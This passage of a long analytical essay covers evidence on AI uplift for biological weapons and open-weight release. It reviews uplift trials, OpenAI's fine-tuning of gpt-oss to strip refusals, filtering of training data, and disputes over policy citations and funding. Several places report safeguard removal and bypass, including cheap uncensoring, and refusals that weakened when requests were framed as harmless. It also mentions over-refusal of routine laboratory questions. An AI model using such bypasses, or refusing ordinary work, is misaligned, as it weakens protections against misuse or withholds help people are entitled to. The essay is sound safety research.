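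Later models score higher on knowledge tests. In 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four such tests, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model the group had previously tested. But the Virology Capabilities Test no longer separates the newest models very well, since the three most recent results in Anthropic's September 2026 report are between 55% and 59%. Such scores reveal little about whether a novice using one of these models would now do better at laboratory work.

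Only another trial could show whether stronger models have an effect, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The forecasters who had seen the first trial's result expected 7% of people with access to models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Righetti estimates that the first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. He proposes running a trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. That would work for a closed model, because the company can tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem, but Righetti acknowledges that it does not work for a release that nobody can reverse.

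## Whether open weights change the risk

Even a trial proving that a chatbot helps people carry out a biological attack would not settle whether developers should keep its weights private. Releasing a particular model adds to the danger only if three things are true:

- The model can help an attacker substantially once someone has removed its safeguards.
- A closed model of similar ability would have refused, or its operator would have noticed.
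- No open model of similar ability is already available.

Suppose an unrestricted model would help 100 people who want to cause a pandemic, and 30 of them could get the same help by bypassing a closed model's safeguards. Releasing the weights would help the other 70. If 90 could bypass the safeguards, release would help only 10 more. If an equally good open model were already available, it would help almost no one else. The marginal-risk framework requires these comparisons, but the uplift trials mostly compared using a model only with using the web.

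### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make the missing comparisons before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" biological capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

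Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss-120b further so that it stopped refusing and performed as well as they could manage on biology. They had in mind a skilled attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. They compared the result with an unrestricted version of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models:

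| Compared with | Tests | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| o3 | SecureBio's four biology tests | About equal on average |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | SecureBio's four biology tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | OpenAI's four biology tests | Usually the best, but clearly ahead on only one test |

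OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified version of gpt-oss did not reach the High capability threshold. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released version did without web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

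The study's main strength is that it tested a modified version of the model, of the kind others could make from the open weights. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A company that tested only the released version would have badly underestimated what the model could do once modified.

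The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its Chinese rivals. The comparison with o3 probably understates the danger. Wallace and colleagues used an unrestricted o3 to represent what an attacker might extract by getting round its safeguards, which in effect assumes that the safeguards stop nobody. If they stop most people, an open model that only matches o3 could still add a lot of risk.

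The case for release therefore depends mainly on the open alternatives and on whether a model at o3's level is dangerous at all. The Active Site trial is somewhat reassuring because participants who used o3 and other models completed no more of the core laboratory work than the control group. But the margin of safety was uncertain. OpenAI had applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent only weeks earlier, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better data or tools might have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss. They also warned that small advances over a series of releases could add up.

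### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

Soice and colleagues proposed keeping dangerous biology out of training data. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biosecurity content and roughly halving several biology datasets. The halving seems to have achieved little, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

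O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full dataset and others on versions without documents that a filter had flagged as related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. On one form of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

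They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, which the MIT exercise with Llama 2 had not done. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training the filtered models on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do, did not give them the knowledge either.

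That is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could cheaply run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get. The research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, while uncensoring Llama 2 cost $200. Nobody yet knows how much effort it would take to produce a genuinely dangerous collection, or how well a model would learn from it.

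The filtered models still performed well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood both further training and supplied passages.

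O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that relies on a search engine adds little, because a person could use the search engine directly. Gopal and colleagues would reply that a model acting as a tutor is useful because it can explain what the person finds. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the accompanying passage. It showed that a filtered model can answer questions about a passage, but did not test whether it can explain a difficult paper or notice a mistake in someone's experiment.

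The models were also small, and the team deliberately stopped training them once they scored 50% on a multiple-choice biology test. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Even so, thorough filtering is the most promising safeguard for open weights so far.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The measured gap between open models and the best closed ones is only a few months, so keeping the best weights private may not hold back dangerous capabilities for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The second figure comes from an index of general ability, on which the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

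Other measurements give a longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier.

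The choice of tests explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks. The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

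These figures don't cover biology, where the evidence is patchier but suggests that Chinese open models have considerable knowledge. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which human experts average about 22%. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

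CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology. The model solved 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These differences are only slightly larger than their standard errors. On a separate set of sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so this test measured the model's safeguards rather than its dangerous knowledge.

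Official testing has focused more on hacking than on biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cybersecurity, although it came out days before the developer planned to release the weights. DeepSeek commissioned a broader outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and could not change or veto the findings. That is a good arrangement, but the assessment appeared in November, months after people could download an earlier version of the model.

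GPT-5.2 came out five months after ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. If biological ability roughly keeps pace with general ability, open models had passed OpenAI's precautionary threshold by June 2026. This is only an inference from general scores, but it weakens the case against releasing another equally capable model, since an attacker could already use GLM-5.2. The case is much stronger against releasing the first open model that is clearly more capable.

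### Closed models' safeguards also fail

Defenders of open weights can reasonably object that closed models are not secure either. UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes weakened when testers presented a request as harmless, and that some refusals still contained part of the answer. OpenAI had switched off its separate biological content filter for these tests, so ordinary users would have faced another obstacle.

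Safeguards that sometimes fail can still stop many people. UK AISI found that safeguards varied widely in strength, mostly with the effort a company had put into them, and that defences for open models had progressed less. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models on 542 expert-written questions. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Only a handful of closed models had the strongest protection, so keeping weights private makes good safeguards possible but does not guarantee them.

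Closed models can also change after release, since companies can repair their safeguards or let them weaken. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and it became no less willing to answer harmless ones, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. These results probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker, because SecureBio had not yet tested how well the refusals withstood attempts to bypass them.

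SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This could support restricting all such open models, but it also means that one company's restraint achieves little if others release similar weights a few months later. The general measurements above put that delay at roughly four to eight months. The delay helps most if governments use it to strengthen other defences. One gap they could close, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, is that US rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA do not bind all private suppliers.

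### What open models offer science and defence

The Belfer Center expects AI to speed up drug discovery and improve the design of vaccines and cell therapies. Most of these are benefits of AI in general, and only those that require access to model weights are reasons to release the weights.

Some benefits do require the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how a safeguard works inside a model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of relying on the developer's service, and a public health agency could do the same to search patient records for outbreaks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models.

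Open models also give scientists an alternative when a closed one is too cautious. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of the questions in a test on standard methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. Such refusals are a real problem, but they are not typical. In the comparison of 52 models, almost all answered almost every harmless question. Companies could also give verified researchers access to more sensitive help.

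Many of these benefits might not require releasing the largest models. The commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* saw little use for the largest models in safety research, and added that developers could filter biology out of small ones without losing many customers. Releasing only small, filtered models would preserve much of the research value at a lower risk. But small models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, so developers would have to start filtering well before a small model became dangerous.

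## How policy papers cited the studies

Policy writers began citing this research as soon as it appeared, months before anyone published a controlled trial. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked every reference on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues. The sources largely support 1a3orn's main finding, that the paper cited almost nothing that compared language models with the web. But 1a3orn missed one such comparison, and Seger and colleagues worded most of their claims more cautiously than 1a3orn suggests.

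### How the classroom exercise changed in the retelling

The MIT classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues was the study most distorted in retelling. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, states that systems like ChatGPT can provide "step-by-step instructions" for creating the deadliest known pathogens, "such as influenza and smallpox". According to 1a3orn, the paper cites the classroom exercise for this claim.

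Soice and colleagues reported otherwise on both points. The students "did not have time" to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol, though the chatbots had pointed them to instructions that scientists had already published. The chatbots also explained why smallpox would be difficult to make, and Soice and colleagues call the virus "strictly inaccessible to non-scientists".

Hendrycks and colleagues say in a footnote that they simplified their style for a wide audience, and they acknowledge that AI systems cannot yet contribute to every risk they discuss. Neither caveat justifies their present-tense claim about what ChatGPT can do. They also predict that AI assistants could give the required skills to "orders of magnitude more people" and so raise the risk by orders of magnitude. They assume that risk grows in proportion to the number of skilled people, but Righetti later estimated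 that it grows more slowly.

Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, made a similar error. In 2023 it brought together senior people from government, industry and universities, and the meeting's chair wrote a statement titled *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*. Helena later wrote on a web page about the project that a chatbot had given graduate students step-by-step "lay-person" instructions, but did not mention that no one with graduate training in the sciences had taken part in the exercise.

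But Helena added two caveats that Hendrycks and colleagues left out. It wrote that such instructions could not enable an untrained person to engineer a pandemic pathogen today, and that the students might have got the same results without AI, given more training and time. The second caveat is close to the objection that the exercise had no control group. Although Helena misdescribed what the chatbots produced, its caveats give readers a fairly good idea of how little the exercise proved.

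Seger and colleagues cite the exercise twice. They write that AI models "may therefore reduce the human expertise required" for risky research, such as some work in virology. Later, they give models that "can materially assist" weapons development as examples of what might be too dangerous to release. Neither sentence misreports the exercise, since the first is hedged with "may" and the second describes a kind of model without claiming that one exists. But readers usually take a reference as a sign that someone has tested the claim, and this exercise could not test either one because nobody in it did laboratory work and no group used the web alone.

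Soice and colleagues are partly to blame for how others interpreted their work. They write in their discussion that their results "demonstrate" that AI can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks, and in their abstract they list "detailed protocols" among the things the chatbots identified. A policy writer who read only the abstract could easily have concluded that the chatbots had supplied the actual instructions.

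### Sandbrink's essay

Seger and colleagues also cite *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an essay in which the Oxford biosecurity researcher Sandbrink separates two kinds of risk. Language models might give more people access to abilities that experts already have, whereas biological design tools might increase the harm that experts could cause. The essay lists four ways language models might contribute: teaching people about dangerous subjects, helping them plan, guiding them through experiments and eventually doing scientific work with little human input.

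Sandbrink's essay is the reference for the claim that highly capable models "could" make it easier for non-experts to obtain known biological weapons. 1a3orn correctly objects that Sandbrink ran no experiments and left the main question unanswered. In the passage 1a3orn quotes, Sandbrink called it an open question "how much" better language models are than search engines at teaching such subjects. By the December 2023 version, the open question was "whether" they are better at all. Sandbrink also described the risks as "still largely speculative" and called for careful studies to measure them.

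This criticism is unfair to Sandbrink, whose essay sets out possible risks so that other people can look for evidence of them. It applies better to how policy writers used the essay. They cited it accurately, since Sandbrink does argue that models could have this effect, but readers might expect the cited source to report a finding rather than make an argument.

The argument itself is better than 1a3orn allows. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into three types:

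- **Somatic knowledge** is physical skill, such as handling a pipette. An AI assistant may do little to replace it.
- **Weak tacit knowledge** consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has written down properly, although someone could.
- **Communal knowledge** is spread among people with different specialities.

Sandbrink thinks AI assistants designed for laboratory work could supply some of the second and third types of tacit knowledge. Distinguishing between types is more useful than treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier that models either can or cannot overcome, because researchers could test each type separately.

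Sandbrink also argues that if AI makes laboratory work look easier, more people will attempt it, making it more likely that one of them succeeds. 1a3orn replies that online videos, textbooks and community laboratories could create the same impression. Sandbrink gives no reason to think that AI would have a larger effect than these.

The December version also cites the classroom exercise properly. Sandbrink summarises what the students found and immediately notes that no group had tried to find the same information on the internet.

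### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked outside experts to test it for dangerous abilities. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the results in its system card, a document about a model's risks and safeguards. Seger and colleagues cite the system card for two claims.

The first claim by Seger and colleagues is that GPT-4 could "re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds". 1a3orn found only a statement that the model had re-engineered compounds "publicly available online", and took this as evidence that GPT-4 added nothing to what was already on the internet. But 1a3orn left out the second half of the sentence, where OpenAI says that some of these compounds could harm individuals or whole populations. Seger and colleagues therefore described the finding correctly, but they omitted the limitations that OpenAI reported. The testers could not get the model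 to engineer new biochemical substances, and its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong.

The second claim is that a tester used GPT-4 to generate the formula for "a novel, unpatented molecule" and had it delivered to their house. This is roughly what happened, but the details in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* make it much less alarming:

- The tester started from a harmless leukaemia drug and was looking for similar compounds that a supplier already sold. The prompt used "novel" to mean "not patented".
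- GPT-4 was connected to specialised tools for searching the literature and working with chemicals.
- The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address. The package still reached the tester's home, but OpenAI did not know whether this was a mistake or whether the supplier knew that the tester worked with a university.

Seger and colleagues present the case as an example of combining a model with other tools, but they don't mention the harmless drug or the supplier's request. 1a3orn doubts that someone who could assemble such a system would need the language model.

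Neither Seger and colleagues nor 1a3orn mentions the most relevant passage in the system card. OpenAI's testers researched a set of questions using both GPT-4 and traditional search engines, and found that the research took less time with GPT-4. In some cases it saved several hours without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information and make it understandable to a non-expert.

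This is the comparison that 1a3orn's principle of substitution calls for. The testers could have found that GPT-4 saved no time, which undermines the claim in *Propaganda or Science* that, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, none of the evidence behind the citations could have produced a reassuring answer.

The comparison is still weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of testers, the number of questions or the times. The testers chose the questions themselves, and the tests covered nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons as well as biological ones. OpenAI's later controlled trial found no such time saving, although its tasks were too short for GPT-4 to save several hours. But the comparison would have supported the argument for caution better than the two examples Seger and colleagues chose, which show little about what GPT-4 adds to a search engine.

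### Six references and three sets of tests

Leaving aside background material on chemistry and automation, Seger and colleagues rely mainly on six references for the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. Several of them draw on the same evidence:

| Reference | Basis | Comparison with the web |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | MIT classroom exercise | None |
| Sandbrink | Argument, historical cases and the MIT exercise | None |
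| Helena's statement | Expert meeting and mostly government documents | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 system card | OpenAI's red-team tests | Informal, without figures |
| Anthropic's article of July 2023 | Anthropic's red-team tests | Expert judgement |
| Washington Post article | Amodei's testimony about Anthropic's work | Expert judgement |

The six references therefore rest on only three sets of tests, none of which was a controlled trial. This supports the complaint in *Propaganda or Science* that the number of citations makes the evidence seem more extensive than it is. But 1a3orn goes too far in writing that everything except Anthropic's statements ultimately rests on the classroom exercise. OpenAI's tests were unrelated to that exercise, and Sandbrink discusses it in only one of the four passages on language models.

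Seger and colleagues cite Helena's statement only to show that there are "pressing concerns" about extreme biological risks from AI. The statement is adequate evidence that experts have these concerns, but as 1a3orn points out, it is not independent evidence that the experts are right.

Seger and colleagues treat Anthropic's work less consistently. They first quote Anthropic's judgement that the effects were "likely small today". A few pages later, they write that the same tests "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks" and leave out the qualification. The second statement is defensible, because Anthropic did expect the risk to grow, but anyone who read only that passage would think the tests had found more than they did.

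The research groups also cite each other, but for different claims, so the citations are less circular than they can look. Seger and colleagues cite the classroom exercise. Gopal and colleagues, who include two of the people behind that exercise, cite Seger and colleagues' policy paper for the point that nobody can stop other people from removing a public model's safeguards. A claim about biology would have been circular only if they had cited the policy paper as support for the exercise's findings.

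The policy papers cite the classroom exercise directly for the biological claim that language models "may permit" people without laboratory training to obtain dangerous samples. The chatbots suggested ways to do this, but nobody in the class tried them.

### Whether the paper asked for a ban

*Propaganda or Science* misdescribes Seger and colleagues' paper. It opens by saying the paper argues that "we should ban powerful open source LLMs", and later refers to criminalising them. Seger and colleagues want developers to decide model by model, avoiding open release by default only where serious threats outweigh the benefits, and they call open-sourcing "a valuable practice in most cases". Their footnote about existing models also supports this reading.

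1a3orn's worry is still understandable. Seger and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce their standards through licences, fines and other penalties, and could specify when developers may release a model openly. Refusing a licence for a model would come very close to banning it. The number of models affected would depend on the regulator's threshold, which Seger and colleagues do not specify. Their proposals could therefore lead to bans on some models, but they do not call for a general ban. The difference matters because the paper's citations are too weak to justify a general ban, but closer to adequate for a duty to assess models before release.

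### Citations of RAND's interim report

RAND's two reports have the same main title and the same three authors, but only the second contains results. A citation of the first may have any of several explanations, some much more serious than others.

A writer can still legitimately cite the interim report for its method or its examples of what the models wrote, since the final report did not replace either. Writers who cited it as a warning before 25 January 2024 could not have known the outcome, because RAND had not announced the results. Citing it as a warning after that date without knowing the outcome was careless. It is more serious if a writer knew that the trial found no significant difference and still presented the interim report as evidence of danger without mentioning the result. To establish this, a critic would need the date of the citation and some sign that the writer knew the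 result, such as a reference to the final report elsewhere in the writer's work.

In the autumn of 2023, Gopal and colleagues at MIT wrote that their results "echo" recent work on planning attacks with chatbots, citing RAND's interim report. The comparison is fair if it means that both teams obtained worrying text from a model. But the MIT study had no control group, and RAND had not yet reported whether such text gave attackers an advantage over the internet. Readers could easily have thought that the two studies had reached the same conclusion. RAND's later results did not match the MIT team's conclusion.

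In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* cited "Mouton et al., 2023" as one of its sources for the view that AI models did not meaningfully increase biosecurity risk beyond existing information sources. The 2023 report could not support this view because it did not compare the teams' plans. The final report of 2024 did, so the citation may simply give the wrong year.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* introduces the classroom exercise with the statement that empirical studies "demonstrate" biological risks from AI. This gives the exercise far too much weight, because the document came out two years later, long after the trials by RAND and OpenAI. But it also reports the reassuring findings and warns that results from 2023 are of little use for judging later models.

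Other writers cited the research more carefully. OpenAI noted that earlier studies had not shown an improvement over the internet, which was one reason to run its own trial. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites RAND's completed study instead of the interim report.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a bioterrorism claim much like the one in the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, but supports it with newer evidence. It argues that AI "could" provide step-by-step guidance, and cites tests on which some models without safeguards already outperformed expert virologists. These tests are clearly better evidence than the classroom exercise because they compared models with people, although their scores do not measure uplift.

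### Citation laundering and carelessness

Citation laundering means making a weak claim look well supported by citing it repeatedly. For example, one paper reports a tentative observation, a second cites it as a finding, and a third cites both as though they were independent, so the claim gains references but no new evidence. 1a3orn does not use the term but makes much the same charge, writing that the citations provide "an illusion of evidence".

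The charge can describe either an effect or an intention. The effect is fairly easy to check. Critics can trace each reference to its origin, count the separate tests behind it, and see whether the wording became stronger as it was repeated. By this standard, the 2023 literature did have a problem. Six references traced back to three sets of tests, and chatbots that had only pointed to published instructions were later described as having provided them.

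Intention is much harder to establish, because careless writers also exaggerate. The direction of the errors is a useful sign, because a writer deliberately building a case should make mistakes that favour it and rarely overlook strong evidence for it. Seger and colleagues do not fit this pattern well. They overlooked OpenAI's comparison with search engines, the most useful evidence for their case in a document they cited twice. They also quoted Anthropic's admission that the effects were probably small.

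Claims sometimes grew weaker as they passed from one paper to the next. Sandbrink made the classroom exercise look weaker by adding a limitation that Soice and colleagues had not spelled out. 1a3orn, who argued for the other side, cut short a sentence from OpenAI, which made GPT-4 look less dangerous. It would be unreasonable to treat that as bad faith, and the people 1a3orn criticised deserve the same charity.

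Mistakes that all favor the same conclusion may still be honest. People tend to check a surprising claim more carefully than one they already believe, so writers who share a worry may exaggerate it without meaning to. Better evidence of dishonesty would be a draft from which someone had removed a caveat, or a writer who repeated a claim after admitting it was wrong. A co-author of the paper by Seger and colleagues accepted in late 2023 that some of 1a3orn's criticisms were valid, so the group's later publications are a good place to look for repeated claims of this kind.

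## Who paid for the research and what that shows

Open Philanthropy funded some of the research behind the case for restricting open weights and several of the organisations that cited that research. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support in their paper. In most other cases, the only visible link is a grant to a person or organisation, and it is unclear whether that money paid for the publication critics object to.

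### The grants to the groups 1a3orn criticised

Open Philanthropy mostly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn lists how much Open Philanthropy gave to five recipients connected with the 2023 papers. Open Philanthropy's records match two of these sums. An October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, gives a higher figure for the Center for AI Safety than 1a3orn's "at least 4 million".

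| Recipient | Amount | Date | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $1,420,937 over three years | Probably November 2022 | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology | Open Philanthropy |
| Helena | $500,000 | November 2022 | Policy work on health security | Open Philanthropy |
| Sandbrink | $77,000 | Not given | Not given | *Propaganda or Science* |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Not given | Politico |
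| Centre for the Governance of AI | At least $5 million | Over several years | Not given | *Propaganda or Science* |

The SecureBio date is inferred from a later grant record, in which Open Philanthropy mentions support from November 2022. The five sums total about $12 million, most of which went to two organisations that work on many risks besides biological ones.

Open Philanthropy probably did not make the SecureBio and Helena grants to obtain evidence against open-weight models. It seems to have made them months before the first MIT exercise and before Meta released Llama 2, and neither grant description mentions AI.

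That defence is weaker for the paper by Gopal and colleagues, who thank Open Philanthropy directly but do not identify the grant or its size. The money may have come through SecureBio or through MIT, where Open Philanthropy gave $264,000 to Kevin Esvelt's research group.

### What RAND received and what it disclosed

RAND received more than all five recipients combined. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both sums.

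Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, instead lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023. The gift's stated uses include a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. This may be the same gift Politico described, since Politico still put the year's total at "over $15 million" in December. The discrepancy matters because only Politico's account ties the money to biosecurity.

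In the funding statement of RAND's final report, Mouton and colleagues credit "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and name no donor. That wording would cover gifts from Open Philanthropy or anyone else, so it does not settle who paid for the study. RAND promises on the same page to disclose who funds its published research, so it could reasonably have been more specific.

Mouton and colleagues also thank Jeff Alstott, who oversaw the group of projects that included theirs. In April 2023, Alstott had sent congressional staff a licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, according to Politico. He stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report. So one of the study's supervisors favoured restrictions before the researchers had any results.

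### Politico's reporting and the replies

Politico's October article was mainly about influence in Washington. It reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, paid more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that this network would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and promote licensing rules that entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

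Open Philanthropy, the funder, had links to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the $10.5 million gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board when the article came out. Matheny had just joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called it "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated the funder or its grantees. He said that the OpenAI grant had supported safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that many grantees did not share the funder's worries about catastrophe. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals. A licence that only the largest developers needed might have this effect, but a ban on releasing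 weights would remove free competitors to closed models.

Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He therefore no longer stands to gain personally, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

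RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said the organization had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". But some employees worried that RAND had become a vehicle for the ideas of effective altruism, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an item in Politico's DFD newsletter. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extreme risks from AI.

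In December 2023, Politico also reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Hiday replied that RAND exists to research critical topics and share that research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, repeated the accusations in a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He puts Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, the sum of the $5.5 million and $10.5 million above. But he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it gave OpenAI a grant rather than receiving one.

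### The House Science Committee's letter

Members of Congress from both parties questioned the research. On 14 December 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was about to fund outside research through its new AI Safety Institute. They complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism and revision, according to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They wanted NIST to award the money openly and hold recipients to normal scientific standards.

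The lawmakers were worried about the process because NIST staff had told the committee in November that the agency planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. The letter does not name the groups, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that two unnamed people told Politico RAND was one of them. RAND did not answer Politico's questions. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

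The letter's footnotes list a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. This was presumably the interim report, since RAND did not announce the final one until six weeks after the letter. Mouton and colleagues thank several reviewers in the final report, but most worked for RAND or held adjunct posts there. The report also cites the committee's own press release to show that better methods of testing AI are needed.

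The letter shows that members of both parties doubted the field's standards, but it does not attribute the weaknesses they saw to Open Philanthropy or any other donor.

### Honest oversight or bought conclusions

*Propaganda or Science* gives two possible explanations for Open Philanthropy's part in the weak studies, an honest mistake or an attempt to buy conclusions. If Open Philanthropy was buying conclusions, it is likely that its grantees would have buried or softened reassuring results and that anyone who published them would have risked losing support. If it made an honest mistake, it would likely have tolerated such results and paid for better comparisons once critics pointed out the problem.

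RAND's null result counts against the idea that funders bought its conclusions. Before the result came out, 1a3orn suggested giving some weight to Matheny's role at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's $15 million when judging the trial. Anyone who predicted an alarming result from those facts would have been wrong. RAND published the result prominently, and the funding continued. Open Philanthropy supported RAND in July 2024 and later gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, apparently the center Alstott had directed. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025.

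RAND, however, is an unusually favourable case. It is large and has many other sources of income, so it risks less by disappointing a donor than a small non-profit would. Open Philanthropy's money also may not have paid for the trial. If it did not, the null result would be little evidence of how the funder treats unwelcome findings, but critics could not count the trial as research it had bought either.

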